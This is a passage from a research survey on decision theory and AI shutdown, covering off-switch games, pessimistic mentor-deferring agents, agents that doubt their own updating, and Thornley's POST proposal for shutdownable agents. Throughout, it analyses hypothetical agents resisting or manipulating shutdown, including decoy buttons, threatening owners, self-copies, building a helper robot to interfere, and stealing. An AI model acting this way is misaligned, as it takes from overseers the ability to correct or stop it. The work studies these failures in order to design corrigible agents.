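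Instructing Rob to do as Alice says whenever the rule permits it works better. If the rule permits Rob to obey a no, then stopping after a no is at least as good as going ahead under at least one probability function in the set. Under that function, asking is also at least as good as acting at once, so the rule can't exclude asking in favour of acting. If the rule doesn't permit Rob to obey a no, Rob will go ahead anyway and loses nothing by asking. By the same reasoning, the rule can't exclude asking in favour of switching off. With a further instruction to ask whenever the rule permits it, Rob would always put the plan to Alice if asking has no drawbacks of its own and her answer is advisory. Rob would overrule her only if the plan were still good under every function in the set.

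Das (2023) also keeps the sets of probabilities, but attributes the problem to how the agent revises its beliefs. Das argues that free evidence does harm only if the updating rule violates a weak "reflection" principle, which requires, roughly, that the agent's present beliefs fit with those it expects to have later. Das proposes an additional norm for choices made over time, under which it is always rational to gather and use free evidence. The norm is related to the idea that an agent should keep to a plan it made in advance.

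In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two changes that might prevent dilation from the start, a different updating rule and a ban on the sets of beliefs that lead to it. In the 2016 paper they say that dilation is not a good enough reason to change how the set's members update. The urn example supports them, since someone who knows which urn the marble came from knows less about its colour than the exact figure of 1/2 suggested.

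### Pessimistic agents that ask for help

Pessimism can also support a guarantee. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that assumes the worst about its plans and hands control to a human mentor when they look bad enough. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and tries to maximise the total, giving less weight to later rewards.

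The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts what it will observe and what reward it will get after any series of actions. It gives each model a probability and updates these as it goes along. At every step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief, for example 95%.
2. It looks for the policy whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable of these models. This lowest figure is the policy's pessimistic value.
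3. It picks one world-model at random, according to the probabilities, and in the same way one model of how the mentor behaves. It then works out how well the mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor would do better than the agent's own best pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if that value is 0, the mentor chooses the next action.

This is close to maxmin, but the agent applies the worst case only to its own plans. It estimates the mentor's performance from a model drawn at random, which may or may not be favourable. In the first example, Rob would not ask because Alice might err up to 20% of the time. If Rob instead drew an error rate at random from that range and asked whenever deferring looked better than acting, it would ask about half the time.

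The agent can also stop worrying about a possibility that the evidence counts against, because the worst case covers only the most probable models and a model that predicts badly eventually drops out. Suppose Rob initially thought it equally likely that Alice errs 5% of the time and that she errs 20% of the time. After 18 correct answers in a row, Rob would assign the 5% theory a probability above 95%. If Rob were 95% pessimistic, it would then ignore the 20% theory, and in the first example it would start to defer.

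Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards 0. Their main safety result covers any event $E$ that has never happened before and that a program within the agent's computing limits could recognise. With high probability, if $E$ ever happens, the mentor and not the agent chose the action that first caused it. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it.

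The proof uses a sort of evil twin of the true world. Let $\mu$ be the model that correctly describes the agent's surroundings, and let $\mu_E$ be a model that agrees with it in every respect until $E$ happens, after which the reward is 0 for ever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can tell the two apart, so $\mu_E$ always keeps the same share of belief relative to $\mu$. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore never drops $\mu_E$ from its worst case. Under that model any plan that causes $E$ is worth 0, so the agent either finds something better to do or calls the mentor. The probability that this protection holds throughout the agent's life is at least

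$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent first gave to the true model and $c_E$ is the twin's probability as a fraction of that. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and the twin is a tenth as probable, 99% protection requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model starts with a higher probability.

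If nobody has ever disabled the off switch, and a program could recognise the act, then disabling it is an event of this kind, and the agent will probably not be the first to do it. But the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will ask about ordinary decisions. If Rob had seen its mentor book hundreds of hotels, booking another one without consulting Alice would not be unprecedented. The agent can also improve on the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one of them yields twice the reward, the agent learns to favour the better one.

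The agent is a mathematical ideal that would take far too much computation to run. Its performance results also don't show how long it takes to catch up with the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler design and gives a rate for it. This second agent's shortfall from its best mentor, added up over $T$ steps, grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so the average shortfall per step goes to 0.

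The new agent maximises expected reward instead of worst-case reward, but its designers make it believe that rewards could fall as low as −L, when they are always between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could lose a lot. If L is 100, a 1% chance of −100 makes a new scheme's expected reward lower than any reward the agent really gets. When the best value the agent can foresee falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until that value recovers. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent, when acting on its own, will not be the first to trigger any sufficiently simple event.

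Designers can therefore make an agent pessimistic without giving up expected utility, which is why Ebtekar and Cohen contrast their method with maxmin. In their method, the agent's caution comes from the range of rewards it believes possible. A fixed override hands control to the mentor, so the handover doesn't depend on the agent's own judgement of whether asking is worthwhile.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how much help an agent needs when it can make irreparable mistakes and may ask a mentor a limited number of questions. In general, any such agent either keeps asking for ever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, there is an agent whose rate of asking and extra risk of catastrophe both fall towards 0.

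*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn a high reward. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to heaven and the other to hell. Neither can be undone, so no agent can learn which is which by trying them. The paper's agent asks the mentor in situations unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. It comes to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. An assistant like Rob would work much more like this than by playing a new off-switch game for every decision, but the paper's agent asks because its algorithm requires it to, not because it has weighed whether the answer is worth having.

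All these results depend on a good mentor, but the mentor's job differs from Alice's in the off-switch game, where she has to judge a plan that someone else made. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might not recognise that a complicated series of actions will end in disaster, even if the mentor would never cause that disaster by accident when acting alone. Their mentor only has to choose an action, and Ebtekar and Cohen likewise require only that the mentors know something safe to do. The mentor also needn't be especially good at the task. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent eventually does as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

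## Keeping to a plan, and doubting one's own updating

The risk-avoidant Rob and the maxmin Rob sometimes book without asking Alice because they would obey her if she said no. At the outset, each prefers to book even if she says no, but expects that hearing a no would change its preference. Whether it asks her therefore depends on how it handles an expected change of preference, as well as on how it scores its options.

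### Three ways to choose over time

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, someone has a dynamic choice problem when a series of choices serves their concerns badly even though each choice in it seems to suit them well. Economists distinguish three ways of responding when preferences shift along the way:

- **Naive choice** ignores the shift. At each step the agent picks the plan that looks best at that moment and assumes that it will carry the plan out.
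- **Sophisticated choice** predicts the shift. The agent works out what it will choose later, treats that as fixed, and picks the best first step.
- **Resolute choice** overrides the shift. The agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it, even if it later prefers something else.

The difference matters in the earlier example of a cautious robot, with $r(x) = x^2$, that hears an advisory answer. The action is worth +3 if the human approves, which has a 90% chance, and is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1 if she rejects it. Before the robot hears from her, its four possible plans score as follows:

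| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Act whatever she answers | 2.52 |
| Act only if she approves | 2.43 |
| Never act | 0 |
| Act only if she rejects | −0.09 |

After the human says no, though, the robot would rather switch off. A sophisticated robot foresees this, so it acts at once. A resolute robot can listen and still carry out the best plan, so it loses nothing by listening. A naive robot also thinks it loses nothing by listening, because it expects to act whatever it hears, but it will switch off if the human says no.

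Only the sophisticated robot has a reason to refuse the question. Campbell-Moore and Salow state that their results about avoiding evidence assume sophisticated choice, and Ahmed and Salow say the same of their version of the Allais case. In Wakker's argument, too, the agent refuses information because it cannot commit in advance to a later choice.

Sophisticated choice may be rare in people. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which very few subjects were sophisticated. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute. A robot that chose as most of those subjects did would not avoid Alice's answer just because it expected to obey it.

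### Machina's objection

The economist Mark Machina objected to how such arguments treat the past. After receiving news, a sophisticated agent compares its options as if the decision began at that moment, ignoring what would have happened if the news had been different. This does no harm under expected utility, because independence makes those other possibilities irrelevant to the choice. But in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued that an agent whose preferences violate independence should not ignore them, because the risks it has already run are still part of the gamble it took.

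If the ticket holder learns that her ticket is among the first eleven and considers only the outcomes still possible, she prefers L2. On Machina's view, she should still count the 89% chance she had of holding one of the other tickets. L1 then still scores 1,000 and L2 still scores 990.1, so she keeps L1 and has no reason to avoid the news.

Such an agent behaves like a resolute one without having to act against its own preferences. This avoids the main objection to resolute choice, which, according to Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, is that it sometimes requires people to choose what they don't prefer. Philosophers still disagree about which way of choosing is rational. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that agents who violate independence need not be irrational, even though some series of choices leave them badly off by their own standards.

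However, a robot built on Machina's lines would respond strangely to a rejection, because its response would depend on how often it had expected the human to approve. With the payoffs in the example, its best plan is to act whatever she answers if it expected approval more than 20% of the time, and to obey her if it expected approval less often than that. Two such robots could receive the same rejection and hold exactly the same beliefs about the action afterwards, yet the one that had more reason to expect approval would go ahead and the other would stop. An overseer who nearly always approves may therefore find that her rare objections have no effect.

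### More evidence, more plans

Ye, a philosopher at Wuhan University, offers a replacement for Good's theorem that applies to resolute agents. Under Ye's principle, an agent that is certain to follow whichever of its available plans looked best beforehand should always welcome free evidence and never prefer less informative evidence to more informative evidence.

The argument is that evidence makes more plans available. Suppose you are deciding whether to take an umbrella to work, and can check a forecast that is right 90% of the time on both rainy and dry days. If you follow it, you will carry the umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. You can't achieve that with a forecast that is only 80% reliable. But you can reproduce the results of the worse forecast by following the better one seven times in eight, at random, and doing the opposite otherwise. You will then carry the umbrella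 on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Ye builds on a 1951 result by the statistician David Blackwell to prove that more informative evidence always adds to the available plans and never removes any.

A longer menu can't make an agent worse off if the agent judges the whole menu by one standard and then sticks to its choice. This step requires only a decision rule under which adding options never makes a forbidden option permissible. Ye notes that most alternatives to expected utility meet this requirement, including many rules for sets of probabilities, but that some theories based on regret do not, as the bakery robot example showed.

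Under Ye's principle, the resolute Rob is always willing to hear Alice's advisory answer. Even the maxmin Rob whose beliefs dilate after either answer can listen, because it can stick to its plan to act. But Rob may listen without obeying. In the example with payoffs of +3, +2 and −1, the resolute robot's best plan is to act whatever the human says, and it follows that plan even after she says no. In the earlier example with payoffs of +1 and −1, where the human errs 20% of the time, the cautious robot's best plan is never to act, so if it is resolute, it will switch off even after she approves. Campbell-Moore and Salow concede that resolute choice restores the advice to gather evidence only "somewhat trivially", and here the robot gathers evidence that it has already decided not to use.

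Resoluteness in effect turns the advisory game into the binding one. A resolute Rob obeys Alice only if obeying was the best plan before it asked. As long as she is right more often than not, that is also the condition for deferring when her answer is binding. For Neth's hotel, the cautious Rob with $r(x) = x^2$ therefore obeys her up to an error rate of 2.0%. If Rob is sophisticated or naive, it would obey a no up to 6.9%. The difference shows if Alice errs, say, 4% of the time:

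| How the cautious Rob chooses | If free to skip the question | If required to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Books without asking | Obeys a no |
| Naive | May ask, and then obeys a no | Obeys a no |
| Resolute | May ask, but books even after a no | Books even after a no |

The word "may" is there because the naive Rob and the resolute Rob are both indifferent between asking Alice and booking immediately, so any disadvantage to asking, however small, would lead either of them to book. If designers can make Rob put every plan to Alice, resoluteness makes Rob harder for her to stop. The naive Rob does what the designers want, but only because it is wrong about what it will do.

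### Doubting one's own updating

Good's theorem can also fail for an expected-utility maximiser that isn't certain to update correctly. *Rational Aversion to Information* (Neth 2023) gives the example of Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. Each available bet wins 1 dollar or loses 2, so she would rather not bet. Before she decides, she can find out how the first toss landed. The tosses are independent, so knowing this can't help her. But she thinks there is some probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second toss will land the other way. She would then take a bet that, by her current probabilities, loses half a dollar on average. Learning the result is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, so she declines to hear it.

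Ann declines because she can't rule out committing the fallacy, though she may never commit it. Likewise, a robot that updates perfectly may refuse to listen if it sensibly doubts its own updating, while one that updates badly will always be willing to listen if it has no such doubts.

In Neth's hotel example, Rob faces a problem like Ann's. Suppose Rob maximises expected utility and Alice's advisory answer is wrong 2% of the time, so that booking is still worth about 2.8 after she says no. Suppose also that Rob thinks there is a probability δ that it would overreact to a no and cancel. Alice says no 11.6% of the time, so listening is worth 40 − 0.32δ, while booking at once is worth 40. If δ is at all above zero, Rob books without asking, again because it might obey her.

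Neth proves that this is general: for any agent that gives some probability to updating wrongly, there is a choice before which it would rather not have some piece of free information. Suppose that after learning $E$, the right probability for some event is $r$, but the agent might mistakenly arrive at a higher figure $q$. Offer it a bet that gains $a$ if the event happens and loses $b$ if it doesn't, with the stakes set so that

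$$r < \frac{b}{a+b} < q$$

and call the bet off if $E$ is false. An agent that updates correctly will decline this bet, and one that makes the mistake will accept it. Learning can then only do harm. The proof assumes that an outcome of any required value is available, and that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act would really be best. Without the second assumption, a mistake might be a lucky hunch.

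Rob's doubt about its own updating, like caution, undermines deference only if Alice can err. In Neth's model, an agent that updates wrongly is still certain of what it has learned. If Alice says yes only to hotels that are good for her, booking after a yes is the right choice however Rob spreads its probabilities over the remaining cases. This argument no longer holds if Rob also considers it possible that it will fail to register her answer.

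In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth gives two reasons to expect such doubts in an advanced AI. First, correct updating is very hard to compute. Cooper showed in 1990 that it is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, a standard way of representing probabilities over many connected variables, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Later work showed that even approximating it is NP-hard, and that for continuous quantities no algorithm can compute it in general. Second, an AI runs on physical hardware that can malfunction, and a capable one would know this. It could not sensibly start out certain that it will never fail, because an agent that gives failure a probability of 0 and then updates correctly can never learn otherwise.

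The hardness results concern the worst cases. A robot needs only one line of arithmetic to work out how a single yes or no bears on whether Alice likes a hotel. The results matter more for a robot that models Alice with thousands of connected guesses about her tastes, moods and honesty.

One might also object that small failures should matter little, and Neth's proof partly supports this. It shows that some bet would lead the agent into a mistake, but not that the agent will be offered that bet or lose much on it. The expected loss from a mistake is always less than $q - r$ times the total stake $a + b$, so a robot whose probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point has an expected loss of at most 1% of the stake. In another of Neth's examples, Ann can learn something useful about a coin of unknown bias from the first toss, and she should look at it unless she thinks her chance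 of overreacting is more than 1/7.

The more Rob expects to learn from Alice, the more it can doubt its own updating and still do better by listening. Suppose Alice errs 1% of the time and Rob fears a malfunction that would leave it unwilling to book, whatever she answers. For Russell's hotel, listening without a malfunction is worth 17.74 and booking at once is worth 10, so Rob should listen unless it puts the chance of a malfunction above about 44%. For Neth's hotel, the figures are 40.09 and 40, so a chance of just over 0.2% is enough to make Rob book without asking. A fear of wrongly ignoring Alice would not have this effect, because a Rob that ignores her does no worse than one that never asked.

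Neth replies that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if its effects are irreversible, and that nobody has shown such failures to be extremely rare. Neth supports the second point by noting that people often send misleading signals about what they want, which is a reason to worry more about Alice's answers than about Rob's updating. But the two problems make each other worse, because Alice's errors reduce what Rob can gain by listening, and a smaller doubt about its own updating is then enough to stop it from listening.

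In Neth's example, Ann is a sophisticated chooser who protects herself against her later self. Ye's principle gives her an alternative, since a resolute agent can welcome evidence even if it doubts that it will update correctly. Ye suggests a device that carries out the chosen plan without further deliberation. Ahmed and Salow describe a similar case, in which a gambler programs a computer to make a bet depend on a fact that the gambler may never learn.

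A binding off switch is a device of this kind. If Alice errs 1% of the time about Neth's hotel, deferring to a binding answer is worth 40.09 to Rob, no matter how badly it might have reasoned afterwards. A Rob that doubts itself therefore has a reason to choose a switch that cuts its power rather than an instruction that it would have to interpret and obey. But if she errs 2% of the time, Rob's best plan is to book the hotel regardless of her answer, so it would not choose to let the switch bind it.

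### When asking is itself a sign

Good's proof also assumes that the agent's choices are independent of the state of the world. Neth notes, citing Adams and Rosenkrantz (1980) and Maher (1990), that the theorem can fail without this assumption under both evidential and causal decision theory.

Newcomb's problem gives an example for evidential decision theory. Suppose you may look inside the closed box before choosing. If you look, you will take the thousand dollars as well, whatever you see, because your choice is no longer evidence about the contents. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty. An evidential theorist therefore expects about a thousand dollars from looking and about a million from not looking, and would pay to keep the box closed. A causal theorist takes both boxes whether or not she looks, and doesn't mind looking.

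Causal theorists have trouble when asking is evidence about the state of the world. Suppose a manufacturer makes a cautious robot that tends to ask and a bold one that doesn't, and sells the cautious model mostly to people who dislike expensive hotels. Rob doesn't know which model it is. The hotel is worth +10 or −10 to Alice, and her answers are right 70% of the time. Rob now thinks there is a 60% chance that she would enjoy the hotel. That probability falls to 20% if Rob finds itself asking and rises to 70% if Rob books without asking.

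If the answer is advisory, asking is worth 0, because even after a yes Rob would think Alice only 37% likely to enjoy the hotel and would not book. A causal Rob reasons that asking can't change Alice's tastes, so it sticks with 60% and values booking immediately at 2. An evidential Rob uses the 70% and values booking immediately at 4. Both book without asking.

If the answer is binding, the causal Rob values deferring at 3 and asks, because it can no longer back out after Alice says yes. The evidential Rob values deferring at −1, because it treats asking as unfavorable evidence about Alice's tastes, so it still books without consulting her.

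## Giving up complete preferences or continuity to secure shutdown

The question so far has been whether Rob, with a given decision rule, still defers. One can also start from the behaviour people want and look for a decision rule that produces it, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) calls "constructive decision theory" in *The shutdown problem*. Thornley's proposal gives up completeness, while Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity.

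Thornley doubts that designers can rely on a robot to share its owner's goals, as Rob does by definition, because human preferences are complex and nobody can yet check what goals a trained system has learned. Thornley therefore aims for a robot that lets people turn it off even if its only goal is to make paperclips.

### Why a useful agent cares about the button

The *shutdown problem*, which Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, is to design an agent that

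1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. These actions differ only in how likely they make it that someone presses the button: say 50%, 10% and 90%. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

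- **Option set independence:** its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- **Backward induction:** it predicts what it will choose at the next step and values its present actions accordingly, as a sophisticated chooser does.
- **Indifference to attempted manipulation:** it doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button, only about what follows.
- **Indifference to equal shifts:** moving probability between two prospects that it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
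- **Transitivity.**
- **Better chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

If such an agent prefers that the button stay unpressed, it will always try to prevent the press, and if it prefers that the button be pressed, it will always try to cause the press. Preventing the press, causing it and leaving the button alone are gambles on the same two outcomes, so the agent picks the action most likely to produce the outcome it prefers. For example, an expected-utility maximiser might value running on at 6 and stopping at 5. If it has a 50% chance of running on when it leaves the button alone and a 90% chance when it interferes, leaving the button alone is worth 5.5 and interfering is worth 5.9.

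The theorem's six conditions do not include expected utility maximization. A risk-weighted agent with a strictly increasing $r$ also wants better odds of the outcome it prefers, at least when both outcomes are certain, so changing the agent's attitude to risk does not avoid the theorem.

An agent with no preference about whether the button is pressed would avoid this problem. But Thornley shows that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference if its preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the other options. When such an agent has no preference between two outcomes, it must value them exactly equally, so even the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it.

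An agent whose job is to discover facts may have a short life or a long one, and in either it may discover from 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Each short life can be exactly as good as at most one long life, so the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other and so has a reason to influence the shutdown button.

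The effort of tampering might deter the agent, so the remaining theorem is about how much effort it would accept. The theorem keeps the assumptions of completeness, transitivity and option set independence, and adds that the agent is indifferent between two lives that achieve the same at every step and end at the same time. A reasonably patient agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down after the first step and running through a second step in which it finds nothing. It will then give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second and find 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, but impatient agents are less useful.

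An agent that never tampers with its button must violate at least one of these conditions, and Thornley goes through the candidates and is left with completeness. An agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be of little use. Training an agent to dislike tampering looks more promising, but no simple formula defines tampering. An agent could build a decoy button, threaten its owner, hide whatever might make her press the button, or make copies of itself that ignore it. Designers couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion to tampering or only an aversion to specific kinds, or whether the aversion would survive an unusually good opportunity to tamper. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the utility function that always leaves the agent indifferent to the button. Such agents violate option set independence, but Soares and colleagues found that they fail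 to be shutdownable in other ways.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, a condition called "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

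Preference here means only a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it picks at random. Someone torn between the army and the priesthood might settle on the army if its pay rose enough, but a POST-agent would still choose at random between a short life and a long one, however many paperclips were added to either.

Random choice also makes the condition trainable. The designers give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and keep it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Suppose an agent plays two rounds and earns 1 in each, but only 0.5 in the second if it repeats its earlier choice. An agent that always chooses the short life earns 1.5, while one that tosses a coin each time earns 1.75 on average. Thornley reports that this method worked well in an experiment with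 simple agents that learn from rewards. These agents are far simpler than an assistant that can browse the web, so the experiment is evidence that agents can learn the condition, but not that it would survive in a capable system.

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lives of different lengths would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because real choices are never between fixed lengths. Resisting shutdown makes a long life more likely, but a competent agent gives every length some probability whatever it does, because it could never correct a probability of 0. It is therefore always choosing between lotteries that include the same possible lengths.

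The argument from POST to the agent's behaviour in such choices has several steps:

1. The agent has preferences only between lotteries that include exactly the same lengths. Designers can train this directly, or it follows from POST and three further conditions. The agent's preferences never run in a circle. It prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the one to some possible result of the other. And if it has any preference between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, it has one in the clearest cases, where one option is almost certain to be better and is never worse.
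2. If the agent lacks a preference between several prospects, it won't pay to make one of them more likely. Someone who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally well, or can't rank them, won't bribe the owner to bias the spin.
3. It follows that the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths, which Thornley calls *Neutrality*.
4. Resisting shutdown nearly always costs time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals.
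5. With more than two options, the agent never picks one that it likes less than another available option.

So whenever resisting has such a cost, the agent doesn't resist. An example with two possible lengths shows how this differs from maximising expected utility. The agent wants paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip at the first step. Each cell gives the probability of that length and the paperclips the agent will have made:

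| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90%, 1 paperclip | 10%, 3 paperclips |
| Resist shutdown | 10%, 0 paperclips | 90%, 2 paperclips |

Allowing shutdown yields 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 1.8, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. The neutral agent compares the options within each column, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in both.

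Column-by-column comparison gives no verdict when each option wins in one column, which would leave the agent unable to make investments. Thornley therefore proves a stronger result, *Neutrality+*. It assumes that the agent meets all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms among lotteries over a single length. It also assumes transitivity, a weak form of independence that concerns only indifference, and a way of putting the utilities for different lengths on a common scale. The agent then prefers lottery $X$ to lottery $Y$ whenever

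$$\sum_{l} u_l(X_l) \;>\; \sum_{l} u_l(Y_l)$$

where $X_l$ is what $X$ offers if the agent's life has length $l$, and $u_l$ is its expected utility. The probability of each length doesn't appear in the formula. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

Suppose the agent manages a bank account and can make either 1 dollar now and nothing later, or nothing now and 3 dollars later. The quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when people will shut it down, although its actual beliefs may be accurate. Designers can change the common scale to make it act as if early shutdown were as likely as they wish.

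These preferences are complete among lotteries that include the same lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world faces only choices between such lotteries, so the gap in its preferences has a direct effect only during training.

### What a neutral agent still does

A neutral agent has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to ask before it acts. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its owner 1 dollar honestly or steal 2. If it is still running at the next step, it will earn another 100 dollars. The chance that people shut it down before then is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works honestly. An agent that maximised the owner's expected balance would work honestly, because that brings in 100 dollars on average, compared with 3 for stealing. The neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in one dollar more whether or not people shut it down.

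Thornley replies that people can then turn the agent off, retrain it to care about the law, and repeat this until it behaves well. That is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, but the correction comes after the agent has acted. For example, a neutral robot whose plan would permanently turn the sky orange would carry out the plan and then let people switch it off.

An agent can also sometimes block shutdown without diverting resources from its goal. For example, it might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley suggests installing several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

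A more troubling case is one where the agent treats its own survival as evidence. In the paperclip example, suppose the agent reasons that if it resists and is still running at the second step, it must be very powerful and will make 10 paperclips at that step. Resisting now scores 0 + 10, against 4 for allowing shutdown, so under Neutrality+ the agent resists. Thornley argues that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no resources into resisting and would almost certainly fail. The agent might also learn more from surviving without any resistance, since this would suggest that people are content to let it keep running. These replies make successful resistance look unlikely, but they depend on the agent's beliefs, which POST does not control.

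### Exploitation through a series of trades

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit them. Suppose a POST-agent has a long life worth 5, and someone offers to exchange it for a short life worth 3. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. It may then exchange the short life for a long life worth 4. After these two trades it has the 4, although it would have refused to swap the 5 for the 4 directly. Omohundro and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have made versions of the argument that agents would notice this danger and fill the gaps in their preferences to protect themselves. A POST-agent that did so would start to care whether its shutdown button is pressed.

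Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by resolute choice. It can plan never to end up with something worse than what it has given up, and keep to that plan. Thornley says it doesn't matter to a designer whether resolute choice is rational, as long as an agent can choose this way, which it clearly can.

This requires only mild resoluteness. Once the agent holds the short life, it has no preference between keeping it and taking the long life worth 4, so it can stick to its plan without choosing something it likes less. By contrast, the resolute Rob that booked a hotel after Alice said no had to act against its preference at the time.

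Neutral agents have another weakness, and it remains in choices between lotteries of the same lengths: they violate independence. Thornley's proof uses a case that can be told with a coin. If it lands heads, the agent will earn 1 and then run through a second step without earning anything. If it lands tails, the agent can leave its switch alone or interfere:

| After tails | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
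|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 80%, worth 1 | 20%, worth 6 |
| Interfere | 20%, worth 1 | 80%, worth 5 |

Once the agent has seen tails, leaving the switch alone scores 7 and interfering scores 6, so it doesn't interfere. Before the toss, the two-step lives also include those that follow heads, which are worth only 1. If the agent plans to leave the switch alone, its two-step lives are worth 1.83 on average. If it plans to interfere after tails, good lives make up a larger share of them and the average rises to 2.78. Adding the 1 for a one-step life gives totals of 2.83 and 3.78, so before the toss the agent prefers to interfere.

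This follows the pattern of Wakker's argument about information. If a neutral agent had to commit to one of the two courses, it would rather commit before seeing the coin, because it foresees that after tails it would leave the switch alone. It would also have a reason to build a second robot in advance, if it could, to interfere on its behalf. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

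Thornley expects it to cause little trouble. Building such a robot takes resources, and if it takes too many, the benefit isn't worth it. The agent would also choose the method that uses the fewest resources and wouldn't use more to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice and shut the agent down. But this argument assumes that the agent needs a device to bind itself. A fully resolute agent can plan to interfere after tails and then do so without one. The reply to the objection about trades is therefore safe only if the agent is mildly resolute, meaning that it keeps to its plan where it has no preference and abandons the plan where it has one.

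### A human who can't rank her options

The human's preferences may be incomplete too. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon extend their signalling version of the off-switch game. In the signalling version, a robot defers to a fallible human only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

They tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with a new utility function and 30 error-prone choices for the robot to learn from. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her utilities never deferred. Robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes deferred, and how accurately they calculated the distribution made little difference.

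A person can look error-prone without making any mistakes. Suppose Alice cares about comfort and money and has no fixed exchange rate between them. If someone makes her choose anyway, she may put slightly different weights on the two each time. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the advantages of option $x$ on the two counts, $t$ the average weight she gives to the first, and $\tau$ the spread of that weight. Benavoli and colleagues show that she picks $x$ with a probability of about

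$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The top of the fraction is the average advantage of $x$, and the bottom is how much that advantage varies from one occasion to the next.

Suppose a traveler rates an expensive hotel 10 points better than a cheap one for comfort and 8 points worse for money, and her weight on comfort averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then picks the expensive hotel 71% of the time. If it were better on both counts, by 10 and 8 points, she would virtually always pick it. Her choices look erratic when her two concerns conflict, at least to a robot that assumes she has a single utility function. If that robot also had one exact estimate of her utilities, it would decide without her. Benavoli and colleagues make this criticism of the usual way of training language models, in which people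 must pick one of two answers.

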